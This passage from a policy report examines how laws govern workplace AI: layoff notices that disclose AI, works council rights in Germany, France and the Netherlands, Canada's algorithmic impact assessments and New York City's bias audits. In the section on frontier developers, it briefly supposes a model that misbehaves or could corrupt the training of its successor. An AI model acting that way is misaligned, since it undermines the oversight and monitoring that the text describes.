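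California's law changes only the content of the notice. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) notes that the thresholds, notice period and penalties stay the same. The state must also publish a quarterly summary of technological displacement, so the public will at least get the answers in a usable form. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026), a bill from January 2026, would write the AI disclosure into the state's WARN statute. That would settle whether employers must answer, but it would not make a layoff with several causes any easier to describe.

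The U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) would require employers to report, within 30 days of the end of each quarter, how many people they had laid off, hired or begun retraining for reasons "substantially due" to AI, and how many posts they had decided not to refill for such a reason. The Department of Labor would publish a summary and the underlying data within 60 days of the quarter's end, and would later decide which private companies to include. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the bill on November 5, 2025, and the Senate referred it to the committee that handles labour matters. Three House members introduced a version in June 2026.

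Counting unfilled posts is an improvement, because it would capture the slow losses that Kinder describes. New York's AI Labor Information Act also counts them. But the federal bill does not define "substantially due", and it contains no penalty for an employer that reports nothing. Employers would report only after the event, so workers would get no warning, and the bill's value depends on what officials and researchers do with the figures.

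Supporters mostly argue that governments are making policy without knowing what is happening. Giella reports that Representative Sara Jacobs, a House sponsor, says Congress needs the data to "legislate accordingly" and prepare the workforce. The sponsors of New York's act say in the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026) that annual figures by industry, region and business size would show where to spend money on retraining. Hawley cites forecasts that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within five years. October's rate was far lower, but figures collected before a rise would make it much easier to tell what caused it.

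The best argument against these measures is that official figures could be worse than none. If employers answer as they have in New York, the government will publish zeros each quarter, and people will cite them as proof that AI eliminates no jobs. The measures would also burden employers, who would have to trace the reasons for every layoff and unfilled post to answer properly.

Tougher penalties may not help. Under New York's automation displacement bill, workers who lose their jobs to AI would get a 90-day transition period, with continued work or pay, or a place on a retraining programme. Employers that break the rules could lose state grants and tax incentives for five years, and wilful violations could cost up to $10,000 a day. But an employer that blames falling demand would avoid these duties unless someone proved that AI was a substantial part of the reason. Making it more expensive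 to admit AI's role gives employers more reason to cite another cause, unless the state has a good chance of exposing a false explanation.

### Ask for facts that someone else can check

Most of a WARN notice is easy to verify, but the employer's reason for the layoffs is not. On November 30, 2026, New York posted two notices from the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges. Money Tracker Daily's *Weil, Gotshal & Manges Layoffs in New York* (2026) reproduces the entries, which give two Manhattan addresses, 731 and 157 affected workers, and a start date of February 4, 2027. Anyone can visit the addresses in February, and payroll records would confirm the numbers. Both entries give the reason for the closure as "Other", which no record could show to be false. A more specific reason would not be much easier to check, because it would still be the firm's own account of why it acted.

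A better form would leave out the cause and require employers to report whether they introduced or expanded an AI system in the department in the past year, which product it was, and which tasks it performs. They would also report how many people did those tasks before and how many will do them afterwards. An employer could lie, but contracts, invoices and staff lists would expose it. The automation displacement bill comes close to this by requiring employers to report the tasks and the supplier, but that duty still depends on a judgement about what caused the layoffs.

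With enough notices, researchers could use such facts to compare departments that adopted AI with similar ones that did not, and estimate AI's effect on layoffs. The facts would not prove that AI caused a particular layoff. Economists already make useful forecasts from the dates and headcounts in WARN notices without relying on employers' explanations. Similarly, a regulator can check how much computing power a frontier developer's model used inside the company more easily than it can check the developer's opinion of how much the model sped up research.

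These notices measure effects on jobs, not whether an AI system is safe. An insurer's scoring software might treat call-centre staff unfairly without replacing any of them, while a reliable system might replace hundreds. A frontier developer that automated much of its research with an unreleased model would have nothing to file if it was also hiring more people. The New York act does include questions about human oversight and risk controls, but the answers would go once a year to a labour department whose task is to report on employment.

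## What does consulting a works council add to notice?

A labour department notified about AI sees only what the employer chose to write, often after the employer has made its decision. A works council can question the employer before it decides, and the council's members work where the system will run. In Germany and the Netherlands, a council can also withhold its agreement to some systems, and French judges have made several companies suspend AI tools until they had consulted their councils. But employers often don't involve councils in the early stages. *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace* (Krzywdzinski and Wotschack, 2026) reports that only 35 percent of the German works councils surveyed in 2025 had a role while the employer was still planning new technology.

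### German rights, applied to one AI tool

Suppose the insurer in the call-scoring example is German, employs 600 people at one site and has not yet bought the software. The Works Constitution Act gives the insurer's works council different rights at different stages of the project.

Section 90 applies first. The insurer must tell the council "in due time" about plans for working procedures, "including the use of artificial intelligence", and hand over the necessary documents. It must then discuss the likely effects on staff early enough for the council's objections to influence the plan. The council might ask whether the software gives lower scores to people with a regional accent, or to people who spend a long time with a bereaved customer. *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung* (Gehrmann, Holdampf-Wendel and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the digital industry association Bitkom, explains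 that the employer must describe how the tool works and what effects it will have, but need not create documents it does not already have. If nobody has tested the software on regional accents, the council can ask for a test but probably can't insist on one. Under section 90 alone, the insurer can buy the software even if the council still objects after the discussion.

The council may want outside help to judge the insurer's answers. It normally has to show that it needs an expert, but since 2021 section 80(3) has treated one as necessary whenever the council has to assess AI. The insurer therefore cannot reply that its own IT staff will explain the software. The two sides must still agree on the expert, the scope of the work and the fee. If the insurer refuses, the council has to ask a labour court to override it.

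The council's strongest right comes from section 87(1) no. 6, which requires an employer to get the council's agreement before introducing technical devices "designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees". German courts have long read "designed to" as "capable of", so software that scores every conversation is clearly covered, whatever the employer intends.

This right falls slightly short of a veto, although *Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* (Brenscheidt, 2026) calls it one. If talks fail, either side can take the dispute to a conciliation committee, which has equal numbers from each side and an independent chair who votes only to break a tie. The committee's decision replaces the missing agreement, so the insurer may still get its software, perhaps with conditions. The insurer pays the committee's costs. If the insurer starts using the software without agreement,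 the council can seek an injunction. Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026) warns employers that a court might also find that staff did not have to follow instructions based on the system.

The employer and council usually aim to negotiate a works agreement, a written contract that binds the employer directly. The insurer's agreement might let managers see team averages but not individual scores, and forbid them to discipline anyone because of a score. Either side can normally end the agreement with three months' notice, but terms on matters that need the council's consent stay in force until a new agreement replaces them.

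If the insurer later wants to use AI in deciding whom to promote, transfer or dismiss, it needs the council's approval under section 95 for any general guidelines on those decisions. Paragraph 2a extends this to guidelines that the employer drafts with AI, so the insurer cannot avoid the requirement by arguing that a computer, rather than management, came up with the criteria. Because more than 500 people work at the site, the council can also demand guidelines where none exist.

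### The Hamburg ruling on ChatGPT

A works council's right to withhold agreement depends on whether the employer can see what staff do with a tool. That point decided the first German case about ChatGPT at work. The employer, a global manufacturer of medical technology, encouraged staff to try ChatGPT and similar tools (Fingerle and Schubert, 2024). Staff who did so had to open and pay for private accounts and use them through a web browser. The employer published guidelines on its intranet but could not see who had an account.

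In December 2023 the works council demanded that the employer block the tools until the two sides had signed an agreement on AI. It then asked the Hamburg Labour Court for a temporary injunction, which the court refused on 16 January 2024.

The court reasoned that the employer had no access to the accounts and so could not learn from them who used ChatGPT, when, or for what. Employment Law Worldview, a legal blog, explains that this held even if staff had to disclose their use of AI, because the employer would learn of it from the staff and not from the software. The browser recorded some usage, but a works agreement already covered the browser. The court also held that the guidelines dealt with how people do their work, which an employer may decide alone, and that the council had identified no concrete danger to health. It added that a council still has the right to be informed and consulted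 under section 90 before an employer introduces AI.

Lawyers who wrote about the case agree that the result would probably have been different if staff had used company accounts, since an employer can usually inspect those. Keßenich, in *First Judgement on the Rights of Works Councils*, advises employers to allow only company accounts, because staff who use private ones may leak confidential data. But employers that follow this sensible advice will probably need the council's agreement, which gives them an incentive to leave staff to their own accounts, where they don't need it.

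The same test has given works councils a say over an Outlook calendar and an Excel spreadsheet, according to the legal network Ius Laboris. The test measures how much an employer can monitor its staff, which is reasonable for labour law but a poor guide to how dangerous a system is.

A later ruling narrowed what councils can demand once the right applies. Councils often want an agreement to specify how long the employer may keep personal data and where it may store them. Gehrmann and colleagues report that in December 2024 the regional labour court in Hesse ruled that data protection law falls outside the compulsory part of the negotiation. The insurer in that case could still accept such clauses, but its council could not use section 87(1) no. 6 to force it to do so.

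### French courts and the pilot argument

The French works council, the *comité social et économique*, has less power over the final decision, but judges have been quick to act when an employer skips the consultation procedure. The Labour Code requires an employer to consult the council before introducing new technology and before deciding to use any method of monitoring staff. The employer must give the council enough time and precise written information. The council's opinion does not bind the employer, but the employer must report what it did with the opinion and why.

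The first AI case began in January 2024, when a company told its works council about new AI applications. The law firm CMS's *Quand le CSE stoppe le déploiement de l'IA* describes what followed. The council asked several times for a formal consultation, the company refused, and in June the council sued. The company opened the consultation in September. In November the council went back to court because staff were already using the tools while it was still preparing its opinion. The company replied that it was only running a pilot. On 14 February 2025 a judge in Nanterre held that the pilot was "a first implementation" and suspended the tools until the consultation ended.

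Other courts soon decided similar disputes. The table includes two decisions about France Télévisions, the public broadcaster, because the judge treated its two tools differently.

| Court and date | Tool | What decided the case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanterre, February 2025 | New applications that use AI | Staff were using them before the council had given its opinion | Suspension |
| Créteil, July 2025 | Generative AI at a press group | AI is new and likely to affect work in the press | Suspension |
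| Paris, September 2025 | New version of an HR chatbot at France Télévisions | Same technology, and no new function likely to affect staff | No new consultation |
| Paris, September 2025 | Generative AI platform at France Télévisions | The whole workforce would get it, with possible effects on how work is organised | Suspension |
| Nanterre, January 2026 | Two skills databases at CS Group France | They would cover all staff and feed into annual reviews | Suspension |
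| Paris, February 2026 | Microsoft's Copilot 365 assistant | A four-month trial for volunteers, with little effect on work | No consultation |

CMS's *L'IA suspendue* describes the Créteil order as the first to rest expressly on the introduction of new technology. The CS Group case shows how broadly "new technology" can be read. The company, which has about 2,000 staff in France, had used a program called Whoz in two business units to record employees' skills and generate CVs. When the licence ran out, it chose two replacements and informed the council without consulting it. The judge accepted the company's argument that Whoz already used AI, and found that the new tools did not do much more than Whoz had.

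The company lost because of how it planned to use the AI tools. The Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre's *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 29 janvier 2026* (2026) relies heavily on the minutes of a meeting between managers and the council. The company had told the court that staff could ignore the tools, but the minutes recorded that adoption would be "inevitable". They also showed that managers would use the data to evaluate people and assign them to projects. CMS's *Déploiement de l’IA* concludes that a tool's effects now matter more to judges than whether its technology is new. Looking at effects is a practical way to recognise a material change, because a council can find out who will use a tool and for what more easily than what a software update altered.

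The Copilot and pilot rulings are compatible, but only just. CMS's *Copilot 365 n'est pas un projet important* points out that the Paris trial had a fixed end and involved only volunteers. An experiment that continues until the tool's adoption is a fait accompli for the council would be different. A pilot therefore needs an end date and a real possibility that the employer will drop the tool.

Grégoire Loiseau, a law professor who writes for the same firm, thinks some judges have gone too far. In CMS's *Intelligence artificielle*, he objects that the Paris judge made France Télévisions consult about its platform while admitting that nobody yet knew exactly how it would affect staff. In his view, a council must first point to a foreseeable risk and cannot rely on an expert's later report to justify the consultation. About 800 employees had already been using the platform for months, so there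 had been time to find any effects.

Loiseau's rule would be hard on councils, because they need documents and often an expert to find out what a tool does. The employer is better placed to know how those 800 people used the platform. He is more convincing when he says that a late consultation is worthwhile only if the company can still change its plans. It often can with software, which is easier to switch off than an office move is to reverse.

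All six are urgent rulings by lower-court judges, and a higher court could rule differently. The penalties are modest. CS Group France faced €500 a day for failing to open the consultation and another €500 a day for failing to suspend the tools, each for at most 90 days, for a maximum of €90,000.

### Dutch consent and the European minimum

Dutch law gives works councils both a right to advise and a right to consent. Under the Works Councils Act, which covers businesses with at least 50 staff, an employer must seek the council's advice before it introduces an important new technology. If it decides against that advice, it must wait a month, during which the council can appeal to a specialised court in Amsterdam. The employer needs the council's consent for rules on staff's personal data and on systems that can monitor their attendance, behaviour or performance. The insurer's scoring software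 would almost certainly need consent.

If a Dutch council refuses, the employer can ask a judge for permission. The judge will grant it only if the refusal was unreasonable or the employer has weighty business or social reasons. If the employer goes ahead anyway, the council can declare the decision void by writing to the employer within a month. A German council that wants to stop a system usually has to apply to a court first.

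All three countries must meet the minimum in Directive 2002/14/EC, the general EU law on informing and consulting employees. It covers companies with at least 50 employees or, if a country prefers, workplaces with at least 20. These employers must consult workers' representatives about decisions likely to substantially change how work is organised. They must provide information early enough for the representatives to study it, and give reasons when they respond to the representatives' opinion. The directive doesn't mention AI and leaves most enforcement to national law. The Cour de cassation (2024), France's highest court for labour disputes, has held that suspending a measure until the employer consults is an appropriate way to enforce these rights.

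Article 26(7) of the EU's AI Act requires employers to tell workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk AI system on them at work. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants, evaluate performance or allocate tasks according to a person's behaviour. The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed it, along with the other rules for such systems, to 2 December 2027.

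Article 26(7) requires the employer only to tell workers that they will be subject to the system, not to explain how it works or how often it makes mistakes. An email on Friday about a system that starts on Monday would seem to be enough, unless national law requires more. Where a German workplace has a council, section 90 already requires earlier and fuller information. The Hugo Sinzheimer Institut's *BR-Rechte beim Personalmanagement mit KI* (2025) links the new duty to the council's general right to information, which would help a council check whether the employer had complied. Article 26(7) will matter most to workers who have no council, because the employer must inform them too. Covington notes that an employer that fails to inform workers can be fined.

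### What happens in practice

The most detailed evidence on councils and AI comes from Krzywdzinski and Wotschack. Their interviewers telephoned managers at 385 German companies in 2024 and 440 in 2025, and spoke to works council members at 224 of these companies in the first year and 233 in the second. Every company had a works council and at least 50 staff. The researchers deliberately chose industries where AI is likely to be useful and included many large companies, so their figures do not describe German business as a whole. In their sample, 62 percent of companies used AI in regular operation in 2025. *Jeder vierte Betrieb nutzt mittlerweile generative KI* (Friedrich and Kagerl, 2026) reports that 24 percent of workplaces in a representative panel of about 15,000 used generative AI that year.

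Employers involve works councils more often after the planning stage than during it. In 2025, 35 percent of councils had a role in planning new technology, 53 percent took part in introducing it, and 44 percent took part in monitoring its use. These figures had not changed significantly since 2024. The question covered new technology in general, some of which may not have triggered section 90. Still, section 90 requires consultation during planning, when the employer makes many of the important design choices. About half of the councils reported a lack of involvement, and Krzywdzinski and Wotschack write that these councils repeatedly have to fight for rights the law already gives them.

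Councils are learning more about AI, though from a low base.

| Works councils' answers | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Management gave us enough information to understand the AI in use | 25% | 37% |
| We had enough opportunities for training | 42% | 57% |
| We have taken no steps to build expertise in AI | 70% | 51% |
| We have used the legal right to an outside expert | 16% | 17% |
| We disagree with management about what counts as AI | 22% | 28% |

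Works councils have made surprisingly little use of their right to an expert. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack suspect that disputes about the definition of AI are partly about money, because the employer has to pay for the expert. Section 80(3) frees the council from having to prove that it needs an expert, but only for AI, so an employer that calls a product ordinary software can demand that proof.

Written agreements specifically about AI are becoming more common, though only a small minority of companies have one. Four of the companies surveyed had one in 2024, and 31 did in 2025. Among the 160 companies surveyed in both years, the number rose from two to twelve, so the increase is not just a result of surveying different companies.

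It is much harder to say whether councils improve the systems. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack found that staff accept AI more readily where the council has a role, but this may be partly because managers are more willing to consult about tools they expect staff to like. Some companies abandoned AI after a pilot, including 21 that had tried it in human resources. The researchers attribute such decisions to AI falling short of expectations, not to councils objecting.

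*Mehr Arbeit, weniger Jobs?* (Pusch, Kudic and Agyepong, 2026) uses another survey of works councils. Many council members reported that AI had reduced workloads, and after two years the workplaces had slightly more jobs overall. Böckler Impuls (2026), the magazine of a foundation close to the unions, takes this as a sign that co-determination helps. The survey cannot show that, because every workplace in it had a council.

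Research on industrial robots offers a better comparison. Böckler Impuls' *Mitbestimmter Fortschritt nützt allen* (2025) summarises a study by the economists Wolfgang Dauth, Sebastian Findeisen and Oliver Schlenker. It found that when factories automated, those with a works council were less likely to dismiss workers, provided more training and had faster productivity growth. This makes it harder to argue that councils only slow companies down. The comparison is limited, though, because a supplier can change an AI system every few weeks, while a robot arm stays much the same after it is installed.

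### Delay, secrecy and late consultation

Employers complain most about the time it takes. The law firm Luther argues that German courts have stretched section 87 to cover practically every piece of software, and that some councils now exercise their rights for the sake of it. Brenscheidt, whose guide is for heads of human resources, worries that retraining a model could restart the negotiations each time. He recommends agreements that require new talks for material changes, but only notice and a fixed review period for minor updates. He also warns that if departments negotiate separately, the council will hold the company to the strictest terms any of them accepted.

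These complaints are more convincing in Germany than in France. A French consultation may delay a project by a month, or two if the council appoints an expert, according to Mondaq. The company in the first Nanterre case could have finished consulting by the spring of 2024 if it had started when it announced its plans. Instead it spent a year in dispute and then had to switch the tools off. German law sets no deadline for reaching agreement. Still, all the companies in the Krzywdzinski and Wotschack survey had works councils, and the share using AI rose by 12 percentage points in a year.

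Companies may also fear that consultation will expose trade secrets. German council members and their experts must not disclose or exploit a trade secret that the employer has expressly declared confidential. This duty addresses much of the concern, but it may also prevent a council from comparing its findings with those of councils at other companies that use the same product.

Unions say the bigger problem is that consultation comes too late or tells the council too little. Yasmin Fahimi, head of the German union confederation DGB, says in its *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2026) that the way companies introduce AI often remains problematic, and the DGB calls for clear new rules on co-determination. Brenscheidt, writing for the other side, concedes much of the point about information. He says councils depend on what the employer is willing to disclose and often receive general descriptions that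 don't explain a system's risks. Sometimes the employer knows little more, because the vendor won't reveal how the product works.

The German government wants to make it quicker and easier to introduce AI while respecting councils' rights. Covington reported in July 2026 that it expected employers' associations and unions to draft proposals. A shorter procedure could suit both sides if it came with a fixed list of facts the employer must supply at the start. If the reform only shortened the procedure, councils would have even less time to find out what they were agreeing to.

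### What a council can do for safety

A council is most useful for faults that show up in daily work. Call-centre staff would soon notice if the insurer's software marked down colleagues who were patient with grieving customers. Their council could collect the complaints and take them to a manager who has to answer them. A council with a good expert could also explain technical documents to staff, as American unions have done with chemical safety sheets.

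The council's questions also create a record. Managers have to say what a system is for and who will use it, and the council can hold them to their answers later, as happened at CS Group France. An agreement can also specify when a person must check the system's output. Brenscheidt suggests, for example, that a manager who accepts an AI system's performance rating unchanged should write down why. That makes it harder to approve many ratings without reading them, though it won't prevent every bad decision.

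The law directs councils towards the interests of staff, but other people may be at risk. If the insurer bought software that wrongly rejected customers' claims, the council could ask about it under section 90. It could insist on conditions only if the software also monitored staff or affected them in another way the law covers. A council also sees only how one employer uses a product, so it is unlikely to find a hidden flaw in the underlying model or hear that the same model has failed elsewhere.

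Many workers have no works council. German employees can elect one in any workplace with at least five staff, but they have to start the process, and most small workplaces have none. Consultation therefore tends to cover large, established employers and miss small ones, which may be less able to assess an AI system themselves.

Works councils are poorly suited to overseeing how a frontier developer uses its own models. Most of these companies are American, and American law does not require works councils. If one of them ran an unreleased model in a German office, the council's strongest right would be over staff monitoring. It could refuse to let the company log everything employees ask the model to do, although a safety team needs such logs to catch a model that misbehaves or an employee who misuses it. A sensible agreement would allow the logs for safety investigations and forbid managers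 from using them to evaluate staff. But the council's right would be the same whether the model was harmless or could corrupt the training of its successor.

Engineers on a frontier developer's works council might understand the risks of a model better than any official, and could press management to deal with them. But the duty of secrecy would cover much of what they learned as council members. Whistleblowing laws might permit some disclosures, but a public authority could not count on learning of the risks unless the developer had a separate duty to report them.

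## Do mandatory algorithmic impact assessments inform anyone?

A works council learns about an AI system by questioning the employer, whereas laws on algorithmic impact assessment require the organisation to assess the system itself and record its findings. These laws can apply where staff have no council, and they can cover harm to customers and the public as well as to workers. But readers see only what the organisation chose to examine. In Canada, the federal departments that write the assessments also score them. In New York City, researchers found that few employers had published the bias audit that the city's hiring law requires, and could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law. Some European assessments go to an authority, which often has no duty to respond. Assessments may still do some good by making organisations think before they act, though there is little direct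 evidence of this.

### How Canada scores a system

Canada has run the best-known scheme since 2019. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to complete an assessment before deploying any system that makes, or helps to make, an administrative decision. An administrative decision is one that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as refusing a benefit. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the duty applies even when an officer makes the final decision. It does not apply to systems in a test environment. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that amendments in 2023 extended the directive to the government's internal services, so it can also cover decisions about federal staff.

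The assessment is an online questionnaire. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* sets out the current scoring, dated May 2026. The 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, cover matters such as whether the algorithm keeps learning while in use, how hard its decisions are to reverse, and whether it uses personal information. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation, including consultations, data checks, audit trails and ways to appeal. The department calculates its risk score as a percentage of 169, which places the system in one of four levels. The requirements in this table come from the directive's 2023 text.

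| Level | Score | Expert review | Final decision | Approval before launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (little impact) | 0–25% | None | The system may decide alone | None |
| II (moderate) | 26–50% | At least one expert | The system may decide alone | None |
| III (high) | 51–75% | At least one expert | A person must decide | The department's most senior official |
| IV (very high) | 76–100% | At least two experts | A person must decide | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

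From Level II upwards, the department must also publish a summary of the expert review and tell the public that it uses an automated system.

Mitigation counts only if the department earns at least 80 percent of the available points. It may then deduct 15 percent from its risk score. Suppose a department wants software to assess claims for a disability benefit. Its answers give a risk score of 90, which is 53 percent of 169, so the system is in Level III. The department has 61 mitigation points, or 79 percent, and gets no deduction. It then adds one more safeguard, worth a single point. With 62 points it passes 80 percent, and the calculation becomes:

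90 × 0.85 = 76.5, and 76.5 ÷ 169 = 45 percent

One point of mitigation takes 13.5 points off the system's risk score, which drops the system to Level II. It may then refuse a claim without a person making the final decision, and the department's most senior official no longer has to approve the system.

The deduction changes the level only for systems near a boundary. Those with risk scores of roughly 86 to 99 can fall from Level III to Level II. The deduction is defensible because good data and a working appeals process make a system safer, and departments need a reason to pay for them. But a human decision-maker is a safeguard too, and the deduction lets a department replace that safeguard with others that may protect claimants less well.

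The department answers every question itself. If it doesn't know an answer, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells it to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but it means a department that hasn't looked into a danger can get a lower risk score than one that has. The Secretariat oversees compliance, and departments must be ready to produce supporting documents, but only Level IV systems need approval from outside the department.

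The timing is better designed. Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase, when the result can still shape the system, and again before launch, to describe what they built. They must publish the final version on a government website before the system goes into use, then update it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

### What a reader can learn from Canada's assessments

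One published assessment concerns software that helps manage the workload in employment insurance, Canada's unemployment benefit. The software looks for cases in which recalculating a benefit would change nothing, so that officers can skip them. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* give it a risk score of 30 and put it in Level I, based on an earlier version of the scoring. According to the document, officers will do the recalculation if a client asks about their file.

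An adviser who helps unemployed people could tell clients that anyone who suspects a mistake can get a recalculation just by asking. The assessment is public, but a Level I system requires no notice, so most clients have no reason to look for it. Clients and their advisers probably don't know that asking helps.

It is harder to say how many systems should have an assessment but lack one. In November 2025 the government released its first register of the AI systems it uses. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries. Of these systems, 39 percent, or about 160, were in production and 44 percent were in development. Only 42 organisations appear in the register, although the federal government has more than 200 departments and agencies.

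Comparing these 409 systems with the published assessments does not give a compliance rate, because there would be far fewer assessments than systems even if every department obeyed the directive. According to Das and colleagues, 86 percent of the systems are for internal use, such as chatbots that search documents or tools that draft text. Many of these do not help make decisions about anyone's rights, so they need no assessment. Systems still in development may not need a published one yet.

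Some entries do seem to belong in both places. One system highlights details for officers who decide whether an employer may hire temporary foreign workers. Another, at the border agency, flags high-risk travellers and goods, and draws on 28 banks of personal data. A reader checking whether these systems had assessments would have to search for each one, because the register fields that Das and colleagues list include neither the impact level nor the assessment. If the search found nothing, the reader could not tell whether the department had broken the rules or decided they did not apply. The government could largely solve this by adding a column in which each department gives the system's level and a link to the assessment, or states why it needs none.

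Das and colleagues also found that about a quarter of the register's entries do not specify what data the system uses. Few explain how staff learn to interpret the output or notice mistakes, and many do not mention the possibility of error, even for tasks such as classifying documents, where errors are inevitable. The researchers warn that registers like this could turn accountability into "a performative compliance exercise".

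They studied the register, though, and not the impact assessments, which cover several of the missing topics, including appeals and data quality. They also judged what departments wrote, not how the systems perform. The register was meant partly to help departments avoid duplicating each other's work, which may explain why so many entries read like product descriptions. The findings are better evidence of what departments volunteer in a short free-text entry than of what they reveal when they have to answer 106 specific questions.

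### New York City's bias audits

Canada's directive binds only the federal government, but New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, binds private employers too. It was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen job applicants or choose staff for promotion must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year and publish a summary of the results. The employer must also tell candidates that it will use the tool and which characteristics the tool assesses.

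The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it recommends 50 of every 100 men for interview and 36 of every 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 36 ÷ 50, or 0.72. American discrimination law has a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 deserves investigation. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so under this law an employer can publish a ratio of 0.72 and keep using the tool. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules also leave the auditor largely free to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

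The law is meant to make employers choose fairer tools to attract candidates, who would otherwise avoid them. But candidates have little power to avoid a biased tool. They can ask for a different selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one unless another law requires it, for instance to accommodate a disability. If the employer refuses, the only way to avoid the tool may be not to apply.

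The weakest part of the law is its test for which tools it covers. A tool counts only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement, which under the city's rules can happen in three ways: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means. Two insurers in New York could use the same call-scoring software to choose team leaders, and only one might need an audit. If the first gives the software's score 40 percent of the weight and the interview and sales record 30 percent each, it needs an audit. If the second gives the score and the interview 35 percent each, it does not, because the score no longer outweighs every other factor. Outsiders cannot see these weights, and a company could change them without telling anyone.

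*Null Compliance* (2024) tested the law a few months after it took effect. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for a job, spending up to half an hour on each. The researchers then checked the findings and asked the employers whether the search had missed anything.

| | Employers | Published an audit | Posted a notice |
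|---|---|---|---|
| Had job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Had no openings there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

These figures do not show that 95 percent of the employers broke the law. Some may not have used a hiring tool, or may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. Others may have sent notices directly to applicants, which the students would not have seen because they did not apply for jobs. Of 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and cannot tell whether the law required one. The blank automation boxes on New York's layoff notices are ambiguous in the same way.

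The study dates from when the law was new and auditors were scarce, and its sample leaned towards the professional employers that hire Cornell graduates. Later figures might be higher, but even with more time, employers would still decide for themselves whether the law applied to them.

The audits that employers did publish look too good. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed people in the audit industry for *Auditing Work*, and some thought that many or even most tools on the market would fall below that threshold. Several audit firms also had clients that paid for a legally required audit and then chose not to publish it. One employer withdrew its audit before the students began their search, and an archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 for two groups.

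Employers have a financial reason to withhold unfavourable audits. The fine is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.72 could help a rejected applicant win a much larger discrimination case. *Null Compliance* observes that some lawyers may conclude that breaking the publication rule is safer. The public audits are therefore probably a poor guide to how fair hiring tools are in general.

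### What the city missed, and what it has done since

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local government, called that enforcement "ineffective" in an audit covering July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material.

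Employer discretion cannot explain that difference, because these companies had accepted that the law applied and had published something. The department had the documents but missed what was in them. The Comptroller blamed the department's procedures, because staff had not used its enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had relevant expertise.

The department also relied on complaints. To complain, a rejected applicant had to know that a tool had scored them, suspect that the law covered the tool, and reach the right office. 75 percent of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 helpline never reached the department. An absence of complaints was therefore very weak evidence of compliance, as the shortage of lawsuits had been under the early WARN Act.

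The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. According to DLA Piper, it promised to route complaints properly, train staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their tools. The last promise is the most useful because an interviewer can ask how much weight the employer gives to a score, which no published audit would show.

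Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in January 2026. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) reports that his first priorities were hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. By November the department had a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. That month, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to list their automated hiring tools in case the department investigated. Levine spoke about the risks of AI at a City Council hearing in October. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* describes his strategy as enforcing existing laws and making the city better able to challenge technology companies.

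New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study and a public report on how algorithmic tools affect employees. The city may have trouble even listing the AI systems it uses. A state audit in August 2026 criticised it for relying on its agencies to report them, according to City & State (2026).

More staff will help the department check published audits, but finding the employers that published nothing requires a different kind of rule. If every large employer had to file a signed list of its hiring software and how it uses each product, including products it thinks the law does not cover, an employer could no longer avoid attention by publishing nothing.

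### European assessments that go to an authority

The European Union requires two kinds of assessment that can give a regulator information. The older is set out in Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. An organisation must write a data protection impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way likely to create a high risk for people. The German insurer would almost certainly need one for software that scores its staff on every call. The assessment must describe the planned use of the data, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures against them. Where appropriate, the insurer must also seek the views of the people affected or their representatives, so its works council might have a say here too.

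The data protection authority does not normally see the result. Under Article 36, the insurer must consult the authority only if the assessment finds that the risk would remain high despite the insurer's planned measures. The authority then has up to eight weeks to reply, which it can extend by six, and its silence does not count as approval. If it thinks the plan would break the law, it must give written advice, and it can prohibit the plan.

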